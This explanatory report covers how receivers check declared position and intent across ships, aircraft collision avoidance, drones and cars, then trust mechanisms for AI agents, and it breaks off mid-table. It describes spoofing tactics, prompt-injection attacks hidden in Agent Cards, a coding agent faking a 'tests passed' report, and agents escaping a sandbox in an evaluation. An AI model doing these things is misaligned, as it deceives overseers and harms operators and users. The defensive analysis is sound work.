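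VeReMi, a public dataset from 2018, lets researchers compare such tests. Its messages come from simulated traffic, so its users know which ones are false, unlike researchers who study real ships. The original version has five kinds of false position.

| What the dishonest car broadcasts | What might expose it |
|---|---|
| The same fixed position every time | The position doesn't change although the declared speed says it should |
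| A random position each time | The car jumps impossibly far between messages |
| A random position near the real one | The car moves back and forth faster than it could drive |
| The real position plus a fixed offset | A map, or another car in the same place |
| Real positions at first, then the last one repeated | An impossibly sudden stop |

A false position at a fixed offset from the true one is hard to detect because the false car accelerates, brakes and turns exactly as the real one does. A faked sudden stop looks suspicious at first, but if the declared speed also falls to zero, the later messages look like those of a parked car. A detector's score on VeReMi therefore depends heavily on which of these attacks the test includes, and a real attacker would choose the ones that evade detection.

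Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when each car sends ten messages a second. Suppose a test wrongly flags one true message in 1,000. A car with 50 others in range receives 30,000 messages a minute, so it would raise about 30 false alarms in that time. Requiring several suspicious messages in a row removes most of these if the errors are independent, but they often aren't, since tall buildings can distort a car's GPS position for many seconds. The car also travels 20 metres for every second it spends waiting for more messages.

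A car that detects a suspicious message can ignore it and report the sender to a central authority, with the signed messages as evidence. If the authority finds the reports convincing, it can revoke the sender's certificates, the credentials that other cars use to check its signatures. It can publish a list of revoked certificates or refuse to issue new ones. The sender may continue broadcasting until other cars receive the list or the sender's current certificates expire.

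The authority shouldn't revoke a car's certificates based on the number of complaints alone, because a dishonest car could report honest ones. A car whose GPS is faulty or under attack will also look dishonest, and revoking its certificates would deprive its neighbours of its genuine warnings. Reports about many cars on the same stretch of road would point to GPS interference, by the same reasoning that Raymaker and colleagues applied to ships.

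### A false position that moves like a real one

A forger who knows the tests can write messages that pass them. The simplest way is to record a real ship's track, shift it two miles to one side and broadcast it under another identity. The false ship's speeds and turns are then believable. As long as the shifted track stays in open water and clear of other traffic, nothing in the broadcast gives a receiver reason to doubt it.

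An anchored ship is even easier to fake. The vessel ahead of the autonomous ship needs only to broadcast a nearly constant position, a speed close to zero and the status "at anchor". Raymaker and colleagues' program wouldn't examine it, because the program excludes shore stations and permanently moored transmitters by discarding any vessel that stays within half a kilometre.

An attacker can also shift a real ship's reported position gradually. Suppose the false signal adds an error that grows at one knot. In the ten seconds between two reports, the error grows by about five metres, which is within the normal noise. After three hours the ship is 5.6 kilometres from its reported position, which exceeds the deviation threshold. But the Kalman filter never raises an alarm, because it bases each prediction on the earlier false positions.

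*Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues, 2022) presents an onboard system for catching slow errors of this kind. The system matches the shoreline in the ship's radar image to the chart, refines the result with buoys and beacons, and compares the resulting position with GPS. It detected simulated spoofing added to data from sea trials in Denmark. This works because the attacker controls the GPS signal but not the coastline. Like an independent measurement of the range to the sender, the check relies on evidence from outside the message.

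A software agent can easily make a false report consistent. A coding agent that reports "tests passed" writes the whole report, so it can include a believable test count and running time. The receiver should reject a report that contradicts itself, but a report without contradictions is only weak evidence that the tests ran.

A receiver can at most check whether a declared plan is possible. A ship 200 miles from Rotterdam that announces it will arrive in five hours would have to average 40 knots, so the announcement is probably wrong. But almost any ship in open water could turn to port two minutes from now, so a receiver can't test a message announcing that turn until the time comes.

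## How do aircraft and road vehicles act on declared position and intent?

An airliner can check another aircraft's broadcast position by sending it a radio signal and timing the reply. Its equipment does this rarely while the other aircraft is far away, and about once a second when a collision becomes possible. If both crews then have to climb or descend, their equipment exchanges the direction each will take, and the crews have only seconds to act. Drone operators and drivers also announce what they will do next, but others usually have more time to see whether they do it.

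### What ADS-B declares

Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) is the aircraft counterpart of AIS. SLCAA's *Part 10D Surveillance and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), part of Sierra Leone's aviation regulations, defines its transmitting half, "ADS-B Out", as a function that periodically broadcasts position, velocity and other information "derived from on-board systems". It is called "dependent" because receivers depend on the position that the aircraft works out for itself, usually from satellite navigation.

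GPS spoofing can therefore make an aircraft, like a ship, broadcast a false position even when its crew is honest. Like AIS, ADS-B has no authentication, so a forger can broadcast signals for an aircraft that doesn't exist.

### Following by broadcast, measuring by reply

Most airliners carry TCAS II, a last-resort collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio sets that also reply to air traffic radar. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the distance, since each nautical mile between the aircraft adds about 12.4 microseconds to the round trip. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing.

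These checks use radio capacity that every aircraft in the area shares. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from Europe's air traffic management organisation, TCAS II normally tracks aircraft out to 14 nautical miles. When many equipped aircraft are close together, each unit sends fewer and weaker interrogations, which can cut the range to about 4.5 miles without any indication to the crew.

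*Hybrid surveillance*, an option for TCAS II since 2006, reduces interrogations by using ADS-B for aircraft that aren't an immediate threat. An edition of *Doc 9863*, the collision avoidance manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the UN agency for aviation), describes two modes of hybrid surveillance. The table combines that manual with EUROCONTROL's account of what happens at close range.

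| Other aircraft | What TCAS II uses to track it | Interrogations |
|---|---|---|
| Not a near threat, with good ADS-B data and a weak signal | Broadcast position | None |
| Not a near threat, but with poorer data or a signal strong enough to suggest it is close | Broadcast position, if it agrees with the measured range | One at first, then one every 10 to 60 seconds |
| Possible near-term collision threat | Measured range and the altitude in the reply | Normally one a second |

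The signal-strength condition is a useful check that takes little effort. A forger can put any position in a message, but a strong signal suggests that the transmitter is nearby, so when the signal is strong the system measures the range before it uses the position.

ICAO's standards set a maximum difference between the range calculated from an aircraft's broadcast position and the range TCAS II measures by interrogation. If the difference is larger, TCAS II doesn't use the broadcast. Thompson (2000) considers this comparison important because it keeps TCAS an independent safety system. *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance* gives the same reason for returning to regular interrogation when an aircraft becomes a near threat. In that paper's simulations, tracking aircraft by their broadcasts significantly reduced the interrogation rate.

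The interval between checks has to suit the encounter. Two airliners flying toward each other may close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. A check every 60 seconds would be far too slow for them at close range, but adequate for an aircraft moving away.

A range measurement can also miss a false position. If an aircraft is eight miles to the north but broadcasts a position eight miles to the east, the measured distance still matches. The measured bearing may reveal such a large error, but EUROCONTROL says the system's bearing resolution may be poor. The sender can also influence the measured range. A transponder waits for a fixed time before it replies, so one modified to reply early would seem closer than it was.

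ICAO found that TCAS II sometimes issued false instructions to climb or descend when hybrid surveillance switched from broadcasts to interrogation, because the other aircraft's ADS-B position had jumped. If a position jumps 200 metres closer between two updates a second apart, then without smoothing it looks like an extra closing speed of 200 metres a second, or almost 390 knots. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* reports that engineers have found a fix and that regulators have issued an airworthiness directive for it.

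### What TCAS accepts without a check

TCAS II measures the distance to another aircraft but takes that aircraft's altitude from its transponder's reply. All TCAS II escape manoeuvres are vertical, and at cruising altitude they are designed to provide at least 600 feet of separation. If the transponder reports an altitude 600 feet too low, a climb meant to pass 600 feet above the other aircraft will lead to its real altitude.

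TCAS II also relies on declared status, because it doesn't track an aircraft whose modern (Mode S) transponder declares that it is "on the ground". This prevents constant alerts about parked aircraft near an airport, but TCAS II would also not track an aircraft in flight that falsely declared itself on the ground. A moving ship that falsely declares itself "at anchor" poses a similar danger, though an officer on another ship can still plot it by radar.

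Even a wrong identity can hide an aircraft from another aircraft's TCAS II. Every Mode S transponder has a 24-bit address that should be unique to one airframe, and TCAS II ignores any other aircraft that transmits the same address as its own aircraft. EUROCONTROL mentions rare reported cases of transponders programmed with the wrong address.

TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet flew towards each other at the same altitude over Mato Grosso in Brazil. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS couldn't detect it. The Embraer's own TCAS, which needs the transponder to work, had gone into standby. The aircraft collided and all 154 people on the Boeing died.

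### How ACAS X uses ADS-B

ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II, warns the crew if the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby, unless the aircraft already has such a warning. It also replaces TCAS II's fixed rules with a table that engineers computed in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move. About once a second, the system estimates each aircraft's position and speed, allowing for sensor errors, and looks up the best action in the table.

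Hybrid surveillance is standard on ACAS Xa. TCAS II uses ADS-B broadcasts to follow distant aircraft, but ACAS Xa can also use them to choose an escape manoeuvre, as long as interrogation continues to confirm the track. If the broadcast doesn't match the interrogation data, ACAS Xa goes back to measured data. EUROCONTROL says this confirmation is required because of jamming, spoofing and inaccurate broadcasts.

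Some aircraft broadcast their position by ADS-B but have no transponder that ACAS Xa can interrogate to confirm it. For these aircraft, ACAS Xa can optionally issue a *traffic advisory*, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft, but it won't issue a *resolution advisory* (RA), which tells them how to manoeuvre. A false traffic advisory takes up some of the crew's attention, but a false RA could send an airliner towards a third aircraft.

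ICAO has accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II since November 2022. An EU regulation now allows either system on the larger aeroplanes that must carry one. EUROCONTROL also mentions a possible version for light aircraft, ACAS Xp, which would rely on ADS-B alone. It would use less radio capacity but would lack the measurement that exposes a false position.

### "I am going up, so don't go above me"

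When TCAS II issues a resolution advisory (RA), the collision may be 35 seconds away at high altitude and 15 seconds near the ground. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II or ACAS Xa, the two systems have to choose opposite directions. Their measurements of the encounter are imperfect and differ slightly, so without coordination both might choose to climb.

Each system therefore sends the other its chosen direction, in the form of a restriction, at least once a second for as long as the RA lasts. If one aircraft is to pass above the other, its message bars the other from passing above. Engineers call this restriction a resolution advisory complement. Under SASO's *SADC Aviation Safety Organization Regulations*, a set of aviation rules for southern Africa, it stays active for six seconds after receipt unless the sender cancels it, so several messages in a row can be lost before it lapses.

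If both systems select the same direction at almost the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its RA. The rule doesn't consider which aircraft is bigger or better placed to climb, but it determines in advance which one has to change, so the systems don't have to negotiate.

The receiver can't verify the other aircraft's intent before acting on the message, but several things make this risk acceptable. A false message endangers both aircraft, so neither crew gains by misleading the other. An unnecessary climb would usually do little harm, while waiting to see what the other aircraft does could use up all the time available. The systems also repeat their surveillance every second, so they can detect a departure from the plan soon after it begins.

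TCAS sends a message that the aircraft will climb, but the pilots usually have to fly the climb, and they may have received a different instruction from someone else.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS II version 7.0. The two systems correctly coordinated their instructions, which were for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The air traffic controller, who didn't know about these instructions, told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction, so both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

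A similar accident had almost happened near Yaizu, Japan, on 31 January 2001. A Boeing 747's crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend instead of an RA to climb, while a DC-10's crew followed an RA to descend. Both crews saw the danger and swerved at the last moment. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the Boeing, but all 677 on the two aircraft survived.

Authentication would have made no difference at Überlingen, because each system sent a genuine message about the advisory it had issued. The Tupolev's crew then didn't follow theirs. Conformance monitoring could have helped, and version 7.0 could reverse an advisory that wasn't working. But the reversal failed in a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft that were converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. EUROCONTROL gives Überlingen as an example and cites eight other occurrences in European airspace in the five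 years after it.

When version 7.1 detects a vertical chase, it tells the crew that is following its RA to reverse direction and gives the other crew an instruction that fits what they are already doing. In an encounter like Überlingen, the Boeing's crew would hear "climb now", while the Tupolev's RA would change from a climb to an instruction to maintain its descent. The system now bases its instructions on the aircraft's observed movement instead of the original declaration. It doesn't use the tie-break by address, which might order the wrong aircraft to reverse.

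A reversal is also risky, because the crew that ignored its RA may be about to obey it. Version 7.1 therefore waits at least 10 seconds after the first RA, to give both crews a fair chance to respond. It also won't reverse in the last 4 seconds, when a pilot probably couldn't complete the manoeuvre. These limits leave the system 21 seconds in which it can reverse if the warning is 35 seconds long, but only one second if the warning is 15 seconds long.

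Engineers published the standard for version 7.1 in 2008, and larger civil aeroplanes in Europe have had to use that version since December 2015. Under international procedures, pilots must now follow an RA even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. This rule addresses the cause of the Überlingen collision more directly than the new software does, because it makes crews more likely to do what their system has declared.

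### Drones that file their plans

Drone traffic management uses declared intent much earlier, before take-off. An operator, or a company acting for it, files an *operational intent*, which describes the blocks of airspace the drone will use and when. If this overlaps with another plan, the operator can change the route or the time.

Under ASTM F3548, a technical standard for drone traffic management, a company that files a flight plan must show that it has the latest version of every nearby plan by quoting each plan's code, which changes whenever the operator revises the plan. This guards against relying on an outdated declaration, but it can't guarantee that the drones will fly as planned.

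Once the drone is in the air, the service monitors conformance by comparing the drone's reported position with its declared airspace. If the drone leaves that airspace, the service marks the flight as "nonconforming" and notifies the operators the flight may affect. If the drone can't return to its plan, the flight becomes "contingent", and its operator declares where the drone may go instead.

The space between planned corridors determines how useful the warning is. Suppose a drone is flying along the centre of a corridor that extends 50 metres to either side when wind starts to push it sideways at 5 metres a second. It leaves the corridor after 10 seconds. If the next drone's corridor begins 40 metres further on, the operators have 8 seconds before the stray drone enters it. If the position report and the warning take 3 seconds to arrive, 5 seconds are left. Without the gap, the warning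 would arrive after the stray drone had already entered the next corridor.

Unlike the radio range measurement in TCAS, this check usually relies on a position reported by the drone itself, so a drone with a false satellite position can appear to stay inside its corridor while it is outside. A helicopter also doesn't appear among the plans if its pilot hasn't filed one.

### When silence costs an aircraft its right of way

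The US rule in force for small drones, eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, requires them to give way to all other aircraft, including helicopters. A small drone may not pass over, under or ahead of another aircraft unless it is well clear. Both requirements apply whether or not the other aircraft is broadcasting its position.

In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a different arrangement, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The table is based on the summary in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026).

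| Crewed aircraft | Small drones, rule in force | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts by ADS-B or an approved alternative | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Silent, but taking off or landing, in busy controlled airspace (Class B or C), or over the most densely populated areas | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Silent, anywhere else | Drone gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |

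The proposal in the third row would make a pilot's right of way depend on a declaration, whereas a ship that sends no AIS signal keeps all its rights under the collision regulations. The proposal would also require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

The crewed aircraft would then have to avoid something its pilot may not be able to see. A helicopter pilot flying at 100 knots who first spots a small, hovering drone half a nautical mile ahead has 18 seconds to recognise it and turn. An ADS-B receiver wouldn't help. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) reports that the proposal would forbid these drones to broadcast by ADS-B because the FAA fears that too many transmitters would overload the frequencies.

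A worse case could arise if a pilot's transmitter fails without warning, because the pilot expects the drone to give way while the drone's operator has no sign of the aircraft. The FAA has asked whether cheap portable transmitters should have to warn the pilot when they stop working. A false broadcast would do less immediate harm, since a drone that gives way to a nonexistent aircraft is only delayed. But someone who wanted to disrupt deliveries could fake many aircraft.

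The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed the right of way. In AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*, the pilots' association AOPA says drones must be able to detect and avoid every crewed aircraft, including those without a transmitter. Some drone operators warn that such a broad requirement would be complex and hard to meet. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B on crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against proposing it because of the cost.

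AOPA pointed out in *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* that aircraft not broadcasting their position would keep their present right of way only in certain places. AOPA's demand would remove most of the danger if drones' sensors worked well enough, because a drone could then give way even to aircraft that were not broadcasting. Cheap transmitters could probably be fitted to more aircraft sooner, but they would not protect a pilot whose transmitter failed.

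AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and is due by 7 December. Until it takes effect, an aircraft's right of way doesn't depend on whether it broadcasts its position.

### Four ways for vehicles to cooperate

Road vehicles travel closer together than aircraft and follow less predictable routes. SAE International's engineering standard J3216 classifies how automated vehicles can cooperate by radio. Suppose a lorry is about to join a motorway from a slip road as a car approaches in the nearest lane.

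| Class | Example message | What the receiver may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | "I am here, doing 80 km/h" | At most, that this describes the present |
| Intent-sharing | "I plan to join ahead of you" | That this is the sender's current plan, which may change |
| Agreement-seeking | "May I join ahead of you if you slow down?" | Nothing about the joint plan until the vehicles agree |
| Prescriptive | A road authority's "Leave this lane" | That the sender expects compliance, if it has the authority to give the order |

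These classes describe a message's purpose and don't establish that it is true. The tests for false positions in connected cars' messages are most useful for messages in the status-sharing class.

If the lorry only announces its plan, the car may keep its speed. In the third class, once the car has agreed to slow down, the lorry has reason to expect a gap. It should still measure the gap before it moves over, because the car may have to speed up to avoid something else.

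In the fourth class, the sender also relies on the receiver. A road authority that orders vehicles out of a lane may be about to send an ambulance down it, so it needs to know whether they have obeyed. TCAS restrictions are somewhat similar, although each aircraft can send one to the other and an address number settles any conflict.

### The turn signal

For about a century, drivers have used turn signals to share their intent. Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left out of a side road in Britain, where traffic keeps left. A car approaches from the right with its left indicator flashing. The driver can safely pull out if the car turns into the side road, but if it continues straight on, it will hit him as he pulls out.

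The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, tells a driver who sees another vehicle signalling to wait and make sure. It warns that the other driver may have forgotten to cancel the indicator, and that signalling doesn't give anyone priority. German appeal courts have often held, similarly, that a driver who has to give way needs more than the indicator before relying on the turn, such as a clear drop in speed or the beginning of the turn itself. These rulings limit the principle of trust in traffic, by which road users may generally expect others to obey the rules. A driver who signals misleadingly may still have to bear part of the damage.

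An approaching driver seldom has a reason to lie with an indicator. The main dangers are that the driver left it on after an earlier turn, signalled by mistake, or has since changed their mind. Connected cars can include the state of their lamps in their signed radio messages, but this adds little to what the flashing indicator already shows.

Software in an automated vehicle typically predicts several possible paths for each nearby car and gives each one a probability. A turn signal raises the probability of the matching path, and the car's speed and position then raise or lower it. The software follows Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a turn by how many times more likely each observation is if the car will turn than if it won't.

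Suppose 30% of cars turn into this side road. Of those that turn, 75% signal, while 2% of those that go straight on have left an indicator flashing. Of every 1,000 cars, 225 signal and turn and 14 signal but go straight on, so a signalling car turns about 94% of the time. Now suppose that 90% of the turning cars have slowed down by a certain point, compared with 10% of the others, whether or not they are signalling. If a car is signalling and has slowed by that point, the chance that it will turn rises to 99.3%.

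That still doesn't justify pulling out. If waiting takes 5 seconds and a collision does as much harm as 10,000 seconds of delay, pulling out is worthwhile only when the chance that the car goes straight on is below 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The chance is about 0.7%, so the automated vehicle should wait until the car begins to turn, as the Highway Code advises.

The same figures lead to a different conclusion for a pedestrian about to cross the side road. If a car signals, he can believe that it may turn into his path, because waiting delays him by only a few seconds. But he can't treat a missing signal as permission to cross. Of every 1,000 cars, 761 don't signal, and 75 of those turn into the side road, or about one in ten.

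## What do signatures, credentials and attestation prove?

An agent that wants to hire another agent over the internet often can't observe the other agent's behavior beforehand and has only a description written by its operator. Cryptography can show who wrote the description and whether anyone has altered it. With the right hardware, it can also show which program is running, but it is much harder to show what that program will do with the job.

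### What an Agent Card declares

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different companies give each other work. Google launched it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that accepts work to make an Agent Card available. The card lists the agent's name, version, web address, login methods and skills. Each skill has a name, description, tags and sometimes sample requests.

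An agent looking for help (the *client*) can fetch a card from a fixed location on a company's web domain, search a catalogue, or use an address that its operator entered in advance. The client then picks the first connection method it supports from the card and sends its request there. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* explains that the protocol defines no standard interface for catalogues, so each operator must choose or build one.

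A2A also doesn't define what a skill description means. Two agents can both list "invoice processing" and do different things. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide on the foundation's site, Ghumare (2026) says a client therefore needs its own routing table or a language model to match jobs to agents. If it uses a model, a stranger's text goes into that model's prompt. Ghumare describes two card attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In *shadowing*, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work. In *context poisoning*, the attacker hides instructions for the client's model in the descriptions or sample requests.

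### Signing the card

An operator can sign a card with a private key, and clients can check the signature with the matching public key. Programs may write the same card with its fields in different orders, so the signing software first converts the card to a standard form, leaving out the signatures. The client converts its copy the same way and checks the signature against the result. If an attacker has changed even one character of the address, the check fails.

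The A2A specification lets operators publish unsigned cards, and it recommends but does not require that clients verify a signature before they trust a card. In the agent framework AG2, operators have to switch on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. An attacker who alters a signed card can therefore delete the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will accept the altered copy.

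An attacker can also produce a valid signature. The signature's header may include a web address where the client can fetch the public key. Someone who writes a fake card can sign it with their own key and give that key's address, and the check will pass. To prevent this, the client has to take the key from a list it already trusts, or confirm that the address belongs to the company it means to deal with. Ghumare writes that signing protects the card's integrity and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This is more accurate than the foundation's announcement, which presents signed cards as a way to verify identity.

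A signed card can also be out of date. The header must identify the algorithm and the key, but it doesn't need a date, and clients may store cards to save traffic. An old card containing a promise that has since been withdrawn can pass the check for as long as the key remains valid.

### Six bases for trusting an agent

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the reasons one agent might have to trust another into six types.

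| Basis | What the receiver relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | An Agent Card |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from someone else | An auditor's certificate |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of an action or a state | A signature, hardware attestation |
| Stake | Money the operator loses if the agent misbehaves | A deposit |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier clients | Ratings |
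| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do or reach | A sandbox |

The signature on a signed Agent Card proves who published the card, but the card's content remains a claim. Hu and Rong find that A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, with some briefs, such as the certificates that secure web connections. This suits companies that already know each other and can list approved partners. Their paper compares the designs by argument, without measurements, so it can't show how well any of them work in practice.

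### Credentials and delegated authority

Suppose an auditor signs a credential, valid for six months, stating that the agent holding a certain key passed a privacy audit on 3 March. The client checks the auditor's signature, the dates and whether the auditor has revoked the credential. It also asks the agent to sign a fresh random number with that key, because otherwise anyone could present a copy of the credential.

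The client still doesn't know how thorough the audit was, or whether the agent has changed since. If the operator installs a different model on 4 March, the credential stays valid until September unless the auditor finds out and revokes it. Shorter credential lifetimes reduce this risk but require more frequent audits. Hu and Rong also warn that receivers may rely on a credential for things it doesn't cover, for example by treating a certificate for one field as evidence of competence in another.

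A credential can also show that a named person or company, the *principal*, has authorised an agent to act. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google, PayPal and others introduced, uses signed *mandates* for this. A mandate can include a spending limit, a summary of the shopping cart and whether a person was present. The merchant can check that the buyer's signature is genuine and that the purchase is within the limit. But the mandate can still be valid if the buyer wanted size 42 shoes and the agent orders size 24, because it proves only that the agent had permission to buy.

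When an agent passes on its authority, valid signatures also don't prevent overspending. Suppose a user sets a limit of €100, and the agent gives two helpers signed permission to spend €60 each. Each merchant sees a valid permission and a purchase within its limit, but the helpers can spend €120 in total. Detecting this requires a shared record of what the helpers have spent, which the signatures don't provide.

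An agent may also discover halfway through a job that it needs more authority. Under the A2A specification, it can mark the task "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. The client can then arrange the permission, refuse it, or pass the request to whoever assigned the client its own task. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity tools for agents, argues that A2A doesn't specify what happens in this situation. That is partly right, because the specification doesn't settle who is entitled to grant the permission or how far it should extend. The specification also warns that if a credential travels through a chain of agents, each of them may be able to read it, and recommends making it usable only by the agent that asked.

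### Hardware attestation and proofs of computation

*Attestation* is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of what software a machine is running. As the program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. The chip then signs the hash and a random number from the client, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

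A matching fingerprint shows the client which program is running, but that helps only if someone has inspected the program. Inspecting a language model is difficult because the same model may follow a rule in one conversation and break it in the next. A malicious message can change an agent's behaviour without changing its fingerprint. The fingerprint covers only software inside the protected part of the machine, so it may leave out tools the agent calls elsewhere. Experiments on language models have shown that an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, can also infer more from an attested label than the label proves.

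Attestation relies on the hardware's key staying secret. Hu and Rong list side-channel leaks and supply-chain tampering as risks. The operator being checked often has the machine in its own building and so may have the best opportunity to tamper with the chip.

A *proof of computation* shows that a particular program produced a particular output from a given input. A *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing private data, such as the model's weights. The client can check the proof quickly, but the agent needs a lot of computing power to make it. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is fairly small by today's standards. Newer systems are probably faster, but a 15-minute proof would have come too late for a ship with ten minutes to decide.

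Another agent could repeat the job and compare the results. This takes about as much work as the original job, and the second agent has to see the input. A language model may give two different but acceptable answers to the same question, so a mismatch doesn't always indicate cheating.

Hu and Rong rate proof as a strong protection against *hallucination*, in which a model confidently states something false. This seems right only for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation. A model can run as specified and still invent a court case, and even a perfect proof of the run would not reveal that the case is invented.

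### Deposits

With a *stake*, the operator deposits money and loses some or all of it if the agent breaks the rules. The client can confirm that the deposit exists and read the conditions for taking it, but can't be sure that anyone will notice a violation. If cheating is hard to detect, the deposit has to be many times what a cheat would gain, which could exclude small, honest operators.

Hu and Rong point out that stakes also fail against an attacker who is willing to lose the money to do damage. An operator can behave well on small jobs and then cheat on one that is worth more than the deposit. Even when the penalty works, it usually comes after the harm.

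### What happened to a public registry of agents

ERC-8004, the draft standard for agents that register on a blockchain, combines several of these mechanisms. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients, and the Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks, such as repeated jobs and hardware attestations. In their 2025 draft, De Rossi and colleagues left users to confirm that the web domain in the registry matches the one on the Agent Card.

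The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid description file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
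| With a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

By these figures, only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents had a valid file and a live service. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were in the correct format but very few led to a working agent, so a client that checked only the format would have learned almost nothing about whether an agent worked.

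The feedback scores don't share a scale either. Reviewers choose their own number and label. One might give an agent 1 for being online and another might give it 95 for quality, and the average of 48 would mean nothing. The registry forbids an agent's owner to rate it, but the owner can do so from another account, which costs a few cents or less to open. Xiong and colleagues identified the fake reviewers from patterns in the records, so they may have flagged some honest ones. The results would still be bad for the registry if half of the flagged reviewers were honest.

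*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on the opening day. Of these, 2,144 linked to a description, and only 72 of the links led to readable data. One account wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records. Liu doesn't treat this as proof of abuse. Labels such as "liveness-check" were common, so the account may have belonged to an automated service that tests whether agents are online.

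*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that another 2026 study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, also found many registrations and little activity. All this evidence comes from the standard's first months, and later versions may do better. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and recommended changes. But they found that none of the three blockchains yet had a working Validation Registry, the part designed for high-stakes jobs.

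### "Never stores customer data"

Suppose a shop's agent wants to send customers' names and addresses to an agent that plans delivery routes. The route planner's signed card includes "never stores customer data" in its free-text description, because A2A has no field for such a promise. The shop could ask for several kinds of evidence.

| Mechanism | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
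| Signature on the card | The holder of the key published the promise | Whether the promise is true |
| Auditor's credential | An auditor found no stored customer data in March | Anything since March, and any system the auditor didn't see |
| Signed mandate | The shop allowed the data to be used for this delivery only | Whether the operator respects the limit |
| Hardware attestation | The program now running is one that inspectors found doesn't save data | What other machines do with data it sends them |
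| Proof of computation | The planned route follows from the addresses | Whether another program copied the addresses first |
| Stake | The operator loses money if someone proves it stored data | Storage that nobody discovers |
| Reputation | Earlier clients were satisfied | Almost everything, because clients can't see what the agent stores |

Hardware attestation comes closest to supporting the promise. Hu and Rong suggest that a zero-knowledge proof could certify that no personal data left a protected area of the machine. But the proof covers only the steps of the computation it describes, so the shop would also need attestation to rule out that the addresses were copied beforehand.

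None of this proves that the agent will never store data, because the evidence covers only the past or, at best, the moment the shop sends the addresses. The operator could install a new version an hour later. The shop can reduce this risk by encrypting the data so that only the attested program can open it. If the hardware is secure, a new version with a different fingerprint can't read the addresses. This takes an option away from the operator, as escrow does for a buyer, so the shop doesn't have to predict what the operator will do. But the addresses still have to leave the protected area, because the driver needs the route and the route contains them.

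The shop can also protect its customers by sending less data. If it replaces each name with an order number, the route planner can't store names, even if its operator is dishonest. This is a constraint in Hu and Rong's sense, and it works without any evidence about the agent. Constraints on an agent's actions can fail, but an agent that escapes its sandbox still can't reveal data it never received. AGNTCY cites such an escape in a 2026 OpenAI security evaluation, where agents used an unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

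### Testing an agent against its card

A client or a catalogue can also test an agent before trusting its card. AgentTrust, an open-source tool described in Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), reads an agent's card and writes test requests of three kinds. For an agent that looks up current weather, they might be:

| Kind of request | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | The weather in Paris | Look it up |
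| Out of scope | Schedule a meeting for tomorrow | Refuse |
| Near miss | How much snow Boston had last winter | Refuse, because this needs historical data |

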